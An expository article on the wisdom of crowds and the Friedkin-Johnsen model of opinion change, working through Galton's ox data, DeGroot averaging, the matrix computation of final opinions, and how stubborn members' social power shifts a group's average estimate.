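# The Friedkin-Johnsen model of opinion change and the wisdom of crowds: how stubborn people shift a group's estimate

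## Why an average of independent guesses can be accurate

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of a group's combined guess at an unknown quantity to be closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. The usual explanation assumes that people guess separately, so that one person's mistake does not affect another's guess. In real groups, however, people talk to each other. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen developed, describes a group whose members keep adjusting to one another while each stays partly attached to a first guess. Stubborn members tend to have more influence on the group's final estimate, and they can move it towards the truth or away from it. Guesses that nobody has influenced provide a baseline for seeing what stubbornness changes.

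### Galton's ox

The standard example comes from a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed about 800 entry cards, discarded thirteen as defective or illegible, and ranked the guesses on the remaining 787. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reports a median guess of 1,207 lb against a dressed weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8 percent.

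Both weights are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the working papers and found that the middle entry, the 394th, was 1,208 lb and that the organiser's letter gave the ox's weight as 1,197 lb. Galton's handwritten draft had the right median and the right error of 11 lb but the wrong weight. He changed the median instead of the weight, apparently to make the subtraction work.

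Galton had left out the mean. A reader named Hooker estimated it at 1,196 lb from the published percentiles, and the physicist Oliver Lodge (1907) wrote to Galton asking for it. Galton replied to Hooker in *The Ballot-Box* (1907), giving the mean of all the entries as 1,197 lb. This matched the ox's weight to the pound, though Galton never remarked on it.

Another correspondent, F. H. Perry-Coste, objected that most people who enter such competitions are butchers and farmers, so Galton had measured the voice of experts, not of the people. Galton answered that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were too wild, but he admitted he had no facts to test this. The objection matters because averaging cannot supply knowledge that the guessers lack.

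### What averaging removes

Let $\theta$ be the true value and $y_i(0)$ the initial estimate of person $i$, meaning the guess before any influence. Split the estimate into parts:

$$y_i(0) = \theta + \delta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the individual bias, the error that person $i$ would make on average over many repetitions of the same task. The remainder $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero and has variance $\sigma_i^2$. The collective estimate $\bar y(0)$ is the average of the $n$ guesses, and its error is $\bar\delta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varepsilon_i$, where the collective bias $\bar\delta$ is the average of the individual biases. Squaring this error produces a cross term whose expected value is zero, because each $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. The expected squared error is therefore the squared collective bias plus the variance of the collective estimate.

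That variance contains $n$ individual variances and a covariance for every pair of people. If the errors are independent, every covariance is zero, and the factor $1/n$ comes out squared:

$$E\big[(\bar y(0)-\theta)^2\big] = \bar\delta^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i^2$$

When everyone's guess is equally noisy, the last term is $\sigma^2/n$, so the typical random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The first term depends on $n$ only through the average of the biases. Biases in opposite directions cancel in that average, but a bias that everyone shares remains however many people join.

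Correlation between errors similarly limits how accurate the average can be. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2[\rho + (1-\rho)/n]$, a formula that *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies to panels of judges. This variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however large the group. With $\rho = 0.1$, the average of a hundred guesses has about the same variance as the average of nine independent guesses, and adding more people never reduces it below that of ten independent guesses.

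Suppose people guess the weight of an ox with a standard deviation of 60 lb. The table gives the typical error, in pounds, of their average (the square root of the expected squared error).

| People | Independent, unbiased | Independent, shared bias of 15 lb | Unbiased, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 61.8 | 60 |
| 9 | 20 | 25 | 26.8 |
| 100 | 6 | 16.2 | 19.8 |
| 900 | 2 | 15.1 | 19.1 |

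The real guesses at Plymouth had a standard deviation of 61.9 lb. If they were independent and unbiased, the mean of 787 of them should miss the true weight by around 2.2 lb, so the exact match took only a little luck.

Ordinary guesses can be biased. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, show that people consistently tend to underestimate large quantities. Across 98 questions from an earlier study, the median of the logarithms of people's guesses was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the right answer, and the factor was nearly the same for 36 questions in their own experiment. With that factor, the median guess for a true value of 10,000 would be about 4,000, and a larger crowd would only make the estimate of 4,000 more precise.

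Experts' guesses can also be biased or influenced by shared errors. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, analysed 8,650 sets of forecasts by professional economists from a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey. The average was more accurate than every forecaster in 1.7 percent of the sets and more accurate than most in 66.8 percent. They then simulated forecasters whose guesses had the same spread but were centred on the true value. The average of these guesses beat every forecaster in 16.3 percent of cases and most in 99.8 percent. In 85 percent of the real sets, the error of the average was larger than would be plausible if the guesses were independent and unbiased.

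Reia and Fontanari conclude that the forecasts are biased, but their test cannot quite show that. A recession that nobody foresaw would make all the forecasts wrong in the same direction even if economists had no standing tendency to err. It takes many contests to distinguish such an accident from a bias, because only a bias keeps the same direction from one contest to the next. In either case, the shared error does not cancel when the forecasts are averaged.

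The shape of the distribution of guesses does not reveal the group's bias either. In *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, Nash (2014) proposed a model in which people start from a typical value and adjust it cue by cue, which produces skewed guesses when the truth is unusual. Under this model, the direction of the skew should indicate the direction of the group's error. But Reia and Fontanari found almost no correlation between the two in the forecasts of national output they examined.

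One more piece of arithmetic often gets more credit than it deserves. For any set of guesses, with no assumption about bias or independence,

$$(\bar y-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2$$

The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the squared spread of their opinions. The political scientist Scott Page named this the diversity prediction theorem. It means that the squared error of the average is never larger than the members' average squared error. The average can still do worse than most members. In one contest, 85 percent of 39 economists did better than their average, because four wild forecasts had inflated the average individual error. More spread doesn't necessarily make the average more accurate, since it usually comes with larger individual errors. Among the output forecasts, sets with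 more spread had larger collective errors.

### Mean or median

Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of voters would reject any other value as too high or too low. He also noted that removing one guess moves the median by only half a place in the ranked list but can move the mean of a small group a long way. He proposed that juries use the median when they set damages.

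The median's drawback is that it generally has a larger random error than the mean, as Karl Pearson observed in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. In a large group with bell-shaped (normal) errors, the median's variance is about 1.57 times that of the mean. If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the median has half the variance of the mean. Jayles and colleagues find that the logarithms of people's guesses usually look more like a Laplace distribution than a normal one.

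Skew can matter more than noise because it separates the mean from the median, and either may be closer to the truth. At Plymouth, the low guesses were more spread out than the high ones. The lower quartile was 46 lb below the median and the upper quartile was 28 lb above it (Galton's text reverses the two sides, but the table beside it is right). The median was too high, and the long lower tail pulled the mean below it to the right answer.

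When people estimate large quantities, their guesses usually have a long upper tail. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) analyzes guesses whose logarithms follow a normal distribution with mean $\log\theta + \mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where $\theta$ is the true value. In a large group, the median approaches $\theta e^{\mu}$ and the mean approaches $\theta e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$. If $\sigma = 1$ and the typical guess is right ($\mu = 0$), the median is exact and the mean is 65 percent too high. If people underestimate enough, the upper tail offsets the shortfall and the mean is more accurate than the median. With $\sigma = 1$, this happens when the median guess is below about 76 percent of the true value.

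How much the choice between the mean and the median matters depends on the data. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, compared the two on 15,455 sets of forecasts and found the median closer in only 50.4 percent. At least half the guessers always do no better than the median, while the mean beat a majority in only 67 percent of the sets.

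When guesses are heavily skewed, their arithmetic mean can be a very poor estimate. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) reports on 144 Zurich students who answered questions about geography and crime statistics. The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than the students' first guesses in 21.3 percent of cases. Averaging the logarithms of the guesses raised that to 77.1 percent. The models of influence below also average guesses, so for quantities like these it makes sense to apply them to the logarithms.

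### When the guessers listen to one another

An influence network describes who listens to whom, and how much. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$'s current opinion, with $w_{ii}$ the weight on $i$'s own. The influence matrix $W$ contains these weights, with one row per listener. No weight is negative and every row sums to 1, so the weights in a row are shares of that person's attention.

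The simplest account of what happens next is the DeGroot model, in which everyone replaces their opinion with the weighted average in their row, over and over:

$$y_i(t+1) = \sum_{j=1}^n w_{ij}\,y_j(t), \qquad \text{or} \qquad y(t+1) = W\,y(t)$$

In *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) trace the averaging model of opinion change to the social psychologist John French and the statistician Morris DeGroot. In French's 1956 model, each person takes a plain average of every opinion they can see. DeGroot's 1974 version allows any weights in that average. French was less interested in agreement than in power, meaning whose starting opinion determines where the group ends up.

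Two people are enough to show the answer. Person 1 first guesses 1,150 lb and person 2 guesses 1,250 lb. Person 1 keeps a weight of 0.8 on their own opinion and gives 0.2 to the other. Person 2 is easier to sway, with 0.6 on their own opinion and 0.4 on person 1's:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

They hold 1,170 and 1,210 after one round, 1,178 and 1,194 after two, and 1,181.2 and 1,187.6 after three. Each round shrinks the gap to two-fifths of its previous size, and both opinions converge to 1,183.3.

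*The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives a quicker way to find that number. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the weights of the two initial estimates in the final consensus. The group reaches the same consensus whether we start from the initial estimates or from the estimates after one round, so the weights must satisfy $x^\top W = x^\top$, which here means $x_1 = 0.8x_1 + 0.4x_2$. Since the weights sum to 1, $x_1 = 2/3$ and $x_2 = 1/3$. Each weight is that person's social power. Person 1 has twice as much because person 2 gives person 1's estimate twice the weight that person 1 gives person 2's.

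A group will reach consensus if everyone puts some weight on their own opinion and at least one person's opinion can reach everybody else, directly or through others. If people put no weight on their own opinions, the group may never settle. In Wolitzky's example, one person listens only to two others, who both listen only to that person. If their opinions start at 1, 0 and 0, they move to 0, 1 and 1 and then back again, forever.

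People can reach a consensus that is less accurate than the average of their first guesses. If the ox weighed 1,197 lb, the plain average of the two first guesses, 1,200, was 3 lb off. The consensus is nearly 14 lb off, and since both people now hold it, they have no disagreement to make them doubt it. Had the ox weighed 1,180 lb, the same conversation would have brought them closer to the truth. The true weight does not appear in $W$, and the consensus matches the plain average for every set of first guesses only if the columns of $W$ sum to 1 as well as the rows.

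On average, the unequal weights have a milder effect than the example suggests. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) shows that if the initial estimates are unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the consensus is also unbiased, with variance $\sum_i x_i^2\sigma_i^2$, where $x_i$ is person $i$'s power and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of their initial estimate. For two equally noisy people with powers of 2/3 and 1/3, the variance is $0.56\sigma^2$, compared with $0.50\sigma^2$ for the plain average. If person 2's variance is double person 1's, the same powers minimize the variance of the consensus, making it more accurate than the plain average.

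### Four things called "the mean"

Discussions of crowds and influence use "the mean" for quantities that can differ. They all differ in an example adapted from Proskurnikov and Tempo. Three people guess 1,150, 1,300 and 1,250 lb for an ox that weighs 1,197 lb. The first and third give all their weight to their own opinion and never change their guesses. The second gives a third of the weight to each of the three people, and gradually moves to 1,200 lb, midway between the other two.

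| Quantity | Symbol | Value in the example (lb) |
|---|---|---|
| True value | $\theta$ | 1,197 |
| Average of initial estimates | $\bar y(0)$ | 1,233.3 |
| Average of final opinions | $\bar y(\infty)$ | 1,200 |
| Value each person ends up holding | $y_i(\infty)$ | 1,150, 1,200 and 1,250 |

The second person's first guess has no effect on the final guesses, and by luck this makes the group's average much more accurate. Under a DeGroot consensus, the last two rows of the table would be the same. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, they usually differ because people may partly keep their first guesses, so some members may not believe the group's final average.

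## The Friedkin-Johnsen model and how to compute its final opinions

The Friedkin-Johnsen model makes one change to the DeGroot model. In every round, people average the group's current opinions as before, but they also mix in their own first guess:

$$y_i(t+1) = a_i\sum_{j=1}^n w_{ij}\,y_j(t) + (1-a_i)\,y_i(0)$$

The sum is the DeGroot average, with weights from person $i$'s row of the influence matrix. The susceptibility $a_i$, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight that person $i$ gives to this average. The remaining weight, $1-a_i$, is the person's stubbornness, and it applies to their initial estimate $y_i(0)$ in every round. Someone with $a_i=0$ never changes their estimate, and someone with $a_i=1$ follows the DeGroot rule.

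People can therefore favour their own opinions in two ways. The self-weight $w_{ii}$ applies to a person's current opinion, which others may already have influenced, while stubbornness applies to the guess they made before anyone spoke.

Suppose three people guess that an ox weighs 1,300, 1,200 and 1,100 lb. Each gives equal weight to the other two and no weight to their own current opinion. Their susceptibilities are 0, 0.5 and 1. In the first round, person 1 stays at 1,300. Person 2 stays at 1,200 because the other two opinions average 1,200. Person 3 moves all the way to 1,250, the average of the other two opinions. In the second round, the opinions of persons 1 and 3 average 1,275, so person 2 moves to 1,237.5, halfway between that average and their first guess.

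### What Friedkin and Johnsen added

In a well-connected group, the models of French and DeGroot usually end in agreement. The psychologist Robert Abelson found in 1964 that a broad class of other models did too, and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to explain communities that stay divided. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe an early answer from Taylor, whose model adds the influence of fixed outside sources such as mass media. Taylor's model runs in continuous time, and nobody proposed a version that runs in rounds until the 1990s.

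Sociologists were already fitting an equation in which each person's settled opinion depends on other people's settled opinions and on personal characteristics. In *Social influence and opinions*, Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) objected that this work assumed the group's opinions had already settled and skipped the process that led there. They divided that process into periods. In the first period, a person's opinion depends only on their circumstances. In each later period, it depends on the group's previous opinions, with weight $\alpha$, and still on the person's original circumstances, with weight $\beta$.

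The model uses a person's first guess in every round because that guess stands for whatever produced it, which for someone judging an ox might be years of work as a butcher. Attachment to the first guess is usually called "stubbornness", but the person need not be obstinate.

The two weights normally sum to 1. Friedkin and Johnsen (1997), in *Social positions in influence networks*, explain that without this constraint opinions can settle outside the range of the first guesses, which contradicts experimental results. For example, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.8$, a group that unanimously guessed 1,200 lb would end up at 1,920 lb.

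In their 1990 paper, Friedkin and Johnsen also aimed to settle a dispute between sociologists who studied conformity and those who studied conflict. They argued that one process could produce both. If everyone else starts with the same opinion, the remaining person moves towards it. If the others disagree among themselves, the result depends on who influences whom, and opinions may stay scattered. The models of French and DeGroot are the limiting case in which $\alpha$ approaches 1.

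In both papers, one value of $\alpha$ applies to the whole group. Friedkin and Johnsen had introduced individual susceptibilities by 1999. The individual version matters for crowds because it lets some members be more stubborn than others.

### Checking what the symbols mean

The letter $\alpha$ has opposite meanings in different papers. Friedkin and Johnsen use it for susceptibility, so someone with $\alpha=1$ has no lasting attachment to their initial opinion. Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2024), in *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds*, use it for stubbornness, which they call resistance, and so does *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion* (2018). In these two works, someone with $\alpha=1$ never changes their opinion. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in the survey *Opinion Dynamics*, write $\lambda_i$ for susceptibility, as do Proskurnikov and Tempo. Proskurnikov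 and Tempo mistakenly write at one point that the model reduces to DeGroot's when every susceptibility is 0, but it should be 1.

Some work, such as Friedkin's *Social Influence Network Theory*, sets $a_i = 1-w_{ii}$, so that a single number determines how strongly people hold on to both their current opinion and their initial estimate. This makes people harder to move than their susceptibility suggests. If $a_i$ and $w_{ii}$ are both 0.5, then in each round a quarter of the person's new opinion comes from other people, a quarter from their own current opinion and half from their initial estimate. When opinions stop changing, that person has moved only a third of the way from their initial estimate to the average opinion of the others they listen to. The three-person example does not use this convention. Its self-weights are all zero, so the convention would make all three people fully susceptible.

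Computer scientists often use a version with no separate symbol for stubbornness. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, give the initial estimate a weight of 1 and each neighbour's opinion a weight of zero or more, then take the weighted average. A person's stubbornness is then 1/(1 + the total weight of their neighbours), so someone with nine neighbours of weight 1 has a stubbornness of 0.1. *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2026), for example, still uses this version.

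It implies that if every tie has the same weight in both directions, the average final opinion depends only on the initial estimates and not on the network, as Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas (2013) point out in *Opinion maximization in social networks*. In fact, it equals the average of the initial estimates. Each person settles where the pull of their first guess balances the pull of their neighbours. Any two neighbours pull on each other equally in opposite directions, so the pulls between neighbours cancel when we add them up across the group. People in such a network can therefore differ in stubbornness without shifting the group's average. To represent stubborn people who shift the average, we need one-way or unequal ties, or a stubbornness that we can set separately from the ties.

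### Solving for the final opinions

When opinions have settled, applying the rule again changes nothing. In the three-person example, person 1 is at 1,300 forever, so the other two final opinions must satisfy

$$y_2 = 0.5\cdot\frac{1300+y_3}{2} + 0.5\cdot 1200 = 925 + 0.25\,y_3$$

$$y_3 = \frac{1300+y_2}{2} = 650 + 0.5\,y_2$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $0.875\,y_2 = 1087.5$. Person 2 therefore settles at about 1,242.9 lb and person 3 at about 1,271.4 lb. Running the rule round by round leads to the same place:

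| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 1,300 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 1,300 | 1,237.5 | 1,250 | 1,262.5 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 1,237.5 | 1,268.8 | 1,268.8 |
| 4 | 1,300 | 1,242.2 | 1,268.8 | 1,270.3 |
| Final | 1,300 | 1,242.9 | 1,271.4 | 1,271.4 |

If the ox weighed 1,197 lb, as Galton's did, the group's average started 3 lb too high and ended 74 lb too high.

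For larger groups, matrices do the same work. Let $A$ be the diagonal matrix with the susceptibilities on its diagonal, and $I$ the identity matrix. The settled opinions satisfy $y(\infty) = AW\,y(\infty) + (I-A)\,y(0)$. Collecting the terms in $y(\infty)$ on the left and multiplying by the inverse of $I-AW$ gives

$$y(\infty) = V\,y(0), \qquad V = (I-AW)^{-1}(I-A)$$

Each row of $V$ contains the weights of everyone's initial estimates in one person's final opinion. In the example,

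$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 3/7 & 4/7 & 0 \\ 5/7 & 2/7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third column is all zeros because person 3, who is fully susceptible, never returns to their first guess. If they had guessed 500 lb, the final opinions would be the same. Each person's social power is the average of their column, here 5/7, 2/7 and 0.

Real discussions often stop early. Friedkin also gives the weights after a finite number of rounds:

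$$V(t) = (AW)^t + \Big[\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}(AW)^k\Big](I-A)$$

$V(2)$ is the matrix to use for a group that revises its guesses twice. In the example, it still gives person 3's first guess some weight, because person 2 heard that guess in the first round and person 3 heard person 2 in the second.

### When the opinions settle

Each round multiplies the vector of differences between current and final opinions by $AW$. If nobody's susceptibility is above 0.5, the largest difference at least halves every round, so ten rounds shrink it by a factor of at least a thousand. For a large group, repeating the rule until opinions stop changing is often easier than inverting a matrix.

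The formula for $V$ can still work when some people are fully susceptible. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that it works if and only if everyone is either at least partly stubborn or influenced, directly or through others, by someone who is. Equivalently, no closed subgroup (one whose members give no weight to anyone outside it) may consist only of fully susceptible people. Person 3 in the example meets the condition because they listen to two people who are at least partly stubborn.

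When such a subgroup exists, its members follow the DeGroot rule among themselves. Two people who each give half their weight to the other will both reach the average of their initial opinions. If they give each other all their weight, they will swap opinions forever. In both cases $I-AW$ has no inverse, so the formula fails even though the first pair settles. If a subgroup settles, we can compute its final opinions with the DeGroot model, then treat them as fixed when solving for everyone else.

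### Tracing an opinion back to a first guess

We can also read $V$ as a set of probabilities. To find where person $i$'s final opinion comes from, we start at person $i$. With probability $1-a_i$, we stop there and record that person's initial estimate. Otherwise, we move to someone they listen to, choosing person $j$ with probability $w_{ij}$, and repeat from there. Person $i$'s final opinion is the average of the estimates recorded over many such walks.

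This works because the expected result of a walk obeys the same equation as a settled opinion. A walk from person $i$ ends immediately at $y_i(0)$ with probability $1-a_i$, and otherwise becomes a walk from one of the people $i$ listens to. Gionis and colleagues derive the result by giving each person a copy that holds their initial estimate and ends any walk that reaches it. Ristache and colleagues state the result with a different stopping probability for each person.

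In the example, a walk that starts at person 3 cannot stop there, so it moves to person 1 or person 2 with equal probability. At person 1 it always stops. At person 2 it stops half the time, and otherwise moves to person 1 or back to person 3 with equal probability. If $p$ is the probability that a walk from person 3 ends at person 2, then $p = \frac12\left(\frac12 + \frac14 p\right)$, which gives $p = 2/7$, the second entry in the bottom row of $V$.

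In the formula, the entries of $(I-AW)^{-1}$ are the expected numbers of visits the walk makes to each person before it stops, and multiplying by $I-A$ applies the probability of stopping at each visit. A walk that enters a closed subgroup of fully susceptible people never stops.

The random walk is a way of calculating, and nobody in the group is actually moving at random. It runs backwards, from the listener to the source. *Influence Networks* (2011), a set of teaching notes, warns against reading the influence matrix itself as a description of people moving between states. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that the same mathematics produces PageRank, Google's original score for web pages. A surfer starts at a random page and follows links, with a 15 percent chance of stopping at each page. A page's score is the probability that the surfer stops there.

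### Why people go on disagreeing

If everyone ends up with the same opinion, $c$, the rule requires $c = a_i c + (1-a_i)\,y_i(0)$ for every person, so anyone with some stubbornness must have started at $c$. However long they talk, a group can therefore reach complete agreement only if all its members with some stubbornness made the same first guess.

How much of an initial gap remains depends on susceptibility. If two people share a susceptibility $a$ and listen to everyone in the same proportions, the social part of their opinions is identical, and their final gap is $1-a$ times their initial gap. With $a=0.5$, a 20 lb gap becomes 10 lb.

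Influence can even create disagreement. Friedkin and Johnsen describe eight people in two cliques of four, with initial opinions running from 0 to 100. The leader of one clique starts at 0 and the leader of the other at 100. The only connection between the cliques runs between two members who both start at 50. With a susceptibility of 0.5 for everyone, these two end at 37.8 and 62.2, because each drifts towards their own clique. (The original table prints 67.2 for the second figure, but *Influence Networks* recalculated it as 62.2, which fits the gap of 24.4 that Friedkin and Johnsen give in their text.)

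Making everyone more susceptible widens this gap at first. It is 12.2 at a susceptibility of 0.25, 35.0 at 0.75 and 36.2 at 0.9. It closes only as susceptibility gets very near 1, when the whole group converges on 50. Higher susceptibility therefore doesn't guarantee that any two people will agree more, because each is also influenced more by whoever is nearby.

Every final opinion is a weighted average of the initial estimates. The entries of $V$ are never negative, and each row sums to 1 because a group that starts in agreement doesn't change its opinion. Final opinions therefore stay between the lowest and highest first guesses. The range can be narrower, because the guesses of fully susceptible people have no weight. In the three-person example, nobody can settle outside 1,200 to 1,300 lb. If the truth lies outside the range of first guesses, this kind of discussion cannot reach it. Friedkin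 concludes that a group needs some variety in its initial positions to examine a question properly.

### Attachment and slowness

A person who barely moves in one round might be attached to their first guess or might be slow to change. Suppose someone starts at 1,100 lb and listens to one other person, who never moves from 1,300 lb. The table compares a DeGroot listener with a self-weight of 0.9 and a Friedkin-Johnsen listener with a stubbornness of 0.9 and no self-weight.

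| Rounds | Slow to change (DeGroot) | Attached (Friedkin-Johnsen) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| 10 | 1,230 | 1,120 |
| 50 | 1,299 | 1,120 |

After one round, the two are identical. More generally, for any Friedkin-Johnsen group, we can construct a DeGroot group that starts with the same guesses and has the same opinions after one round. If people in an experiment revise their guesses only once, we therefore can't distinguish attachment from slowness and have to assume one or the other.

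In the DeGroot model, if everyone halves the weight they give to other people, the group only takes longer to reach the same consensus, as *Influence Networks* shows for two people. If only one person slows down in this way, the group still reaches a consensus, but one closer to that person's first guess.

Even slight stubbornness can have a large effect if the discussion lasts long enough. If two people give equal weight to both current opinions, and one has a stubbornness of 0.01 while the other has none, both eventually settle on the stubborn person's initial estimate. After one round, they are both near the midpoint of their initial estimates. The remaining distance to the stubborn person's initial estimate then shrinks by half a percent per round, so halving it takes about 138 rounds. For a conversation of realistic length, the opinions after a few rounds would be a better guide than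 the final ones.

### Opinions as a compromise

Bindel and colleagues give the model another interpretation, in which people dislike both disagreeing with others and departing from their own view. With individual susceptibilities, as Proskurnikov and Tempo write it, person $i$'s cost is

$$a_i\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,(y_i-y_j)^2 + (1-a_i)\,\big(y_i-y_i(0)\big)^2$$

If person $i$ has no self-weight, the Friedkin-Johnsen rule gives them the opinion that minimizes this cost, given everyone else's current opinions. The final opinions are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could lower their own cost by changing only their own opinion. This does not show that people really experience such costs, because a weighted average always minimizes a sum of squared distances, so any averaging rule can be interpreted this way.

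This interpretation raises the question of whether the group could do better by coordinating. Bindel and colleagues consider three people in a line, each connected only to their neighbours, with initial opinions of 0, 1/2 and 1. Each person gives a weight of 1 to their own initial opinion and to each neighbour. The middle person stays at 1/2, the outer two settle at 1/4 and 3/4, and their costs add up to 3/8. If the outer two moved further in, to 1/3 and 2/3, the total would fall to 1/3. They don't, because each ignores how their position affects the middle person's cost. The total cost at equilibrium is therefore 9/8 of the minimum, and Bindel and colleagues prove that this ratio is never higher when ties have equal weights in both directions.

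There is no such limit when influence is one-way. If many followers start at 0 and listen to a leader who starts at 1 and listens to nobody, the followers all settle at 1/2. Their combined cost grows with the number of followers, but the total would fall to 1 if the leader moved to 0. If the leader listened to one follower, the leader would settle at 2/3 and all the followers at 1/3.

A lower total cost does not mean a more accurate group. If the truth were 1 and the leader moved to 0, the followers' costs would fall and the leader's would rise, but the whole group would be wrong.

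The compromise also changes what a "final opinion" is. Friedkin and Johnsen describe opinions that people actually come to hold. Bindel and colleagues separate a fixed internal opinion from an overall opinion that compromises with other people, and Ristache and colleagues go further, treating the internal opinion as private and the overall opinion as public. The equations are the same, but the forecasts for a secret ballot after the discussion differ. The ballot will return the final opinions if people's beliefs have changed, but if they have only adjusted what they say in public, it will return their initial estimates and therefore the group's original average.

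## How far stubborn people shift the group's average

To find the group's final average straight from the first guesses, we can average the rows of $V$:

$$\bar y(\infty) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n y_j(\infty) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\sum_{i=1}^n V_{ji}\,y_i(0) = \sum_{i=1}^n x_i\,y_i(0), \qquad x_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n V_{ji}$$

The weight $x_i$ is person $i$'s social power. Friedkin (2015), in *The Problem of Social Control and Coordination of Complex Systems in Sociology*, defines it as the average influence, direct and indirect, of a person's initial opinion on the group's final opinions. No power is negative, and the powers sum to 1 because every row of $V$ sums to 1.

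In the three-person example, the powers are 5/7, 2/7 and 0, so the final average is $\frac57\cdot 1300 + \frac27\cdot 1200 \approx 1{,}271.4$ lb. We can calculate this without first working out the three final opinions.

The average includes each person's influence on their own final opinion. A person who listens to nobody, and to whom nobody listens, still has a power of $1/n$, because their unchanged guess is one of the $n$ opinions in the group's average.

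A person's social power is their weight in the group's consensus in the DeGroot model, but in the Friedkin-Johnsen model it is their weight in the group's average opinion, which perhaps nobody holds. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that when everyone has the same susceptibility, each person's power is $1/n$ at a susceptibility of 0. As susceptibility approaches 1, the powers approach those of the DeGroot model, provided that the DeGroot model reaches a consensus.

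### The shift as a covariance

Before any influence, every guess has a weight of $1/n$ in the average. The shift is the difference between the two averages:

$$\bar y(\infty)-\bar y(0) = \sum_{i=1}^n\Big(x_i-\frac1n\Big)\,y_i(0) = n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(x,\,y(0)\big)$$

The second step works because the average power is always $1/n$, so the deviations from it sum to zero. Subtracting the group's average from every initial estimate therefore leaves the sum unchanged. The result is a sum of products of two deviations, which equals $n$ times the covariance between power and initial estimates across the group.

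The average therefore rises if the more powerful people guessed higher than the others, and falls if they guessed lower. In the three-person example, the deviations in power are 8/21, −1/21 and −7/21, and the shift is 71.4 lb.

The shift also equals the product of three factors: the correlation between power and guesses, the standard deviation of the guesses, and the standard deviation of the powers divided by their mean. In the example these are 0.99, 81.6 lb and 0.88. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the shift cannot exceed the product of the other two factors. Even very unequal power therefore shifts the average only slightly when the group's first guesses nearly agree.

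Unequal power also doesn't shift the group's average if the powerful people's starting opinions cancel out. In the two cliques that Friedkin and Johnsen describe, with a susceptibility of 0.5, each leader has a power of 0.21, and the other six people have about 0.1 each. The leaders start at 0 and 100, and the group's average starts and ends at 50. If both leaders had started at 100, the average would have risen from 62.5 to 70.8, with the same network and powers. In data from four experiments with 2,885 people, *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* likewise finds that the effect of concentrated influence depends on how the first guesses are distributed.

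### When everyone listens to everyone equally

Social power usually requires a matrix inverse, but there is a simple formula for a group in which everyone gives a weight of $1/n$ to each current opinion, including their own. All the members then hear the same thing, the group's average. Call its final value $m$. Person $i$ settles at $a_i m + (1-a_i)\,y_i(0)$, and the average of these final opinions must itself be $m$:

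$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i\,m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-a_i)\,y_i(0)$$

Collecting the terms in $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{\sum_i (1-a_i)\,y_i(0)}{\sum_j (1-a_j)}, \qquad x_i = \frac{1-a_i}{\sum_j (1-a_j)}$$

A person's power over the group's final average is their share of the group's total stubbornness. If everyone became half as stubborn, these shares would not change, so the final opinions would be closer together but have the same average.

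Suppose ten people guess the weight of an ox that weighs 1,198 lb, the figure Galton published. Nine of them have a stubbornness of 0.1 and their guesses average 1,190 lb. The tenth guesses 1,270 lb and never moves. The first guesses average exactly 1,198 lb. The group's total stubbornness is $9\times 0.1 + 1 = 1.9$, so the immovable person has a power of $1/1.9$, or about 0.53, and each of the others has about 0.05. The final average is

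$$\frac{0.9\times 1190 + 1\times 1270}{1.9} \approx 1{,}232\ \text{lb}$$

One person in ten has moved the average by 34 lb. The opinions of the other nine now average about 1,228 lb, although their initial guesses averaged 8 lb too low.

Concentrated power also makes the group's average less precise. If the errors are independent and have the same variance, an average with weights $x_i$ is as precise as a plain average of $1/\sum_i x_i^2$ guesses, a number that survey statisticians call the effective sample size. For this group of ten people, it is about 3.3.

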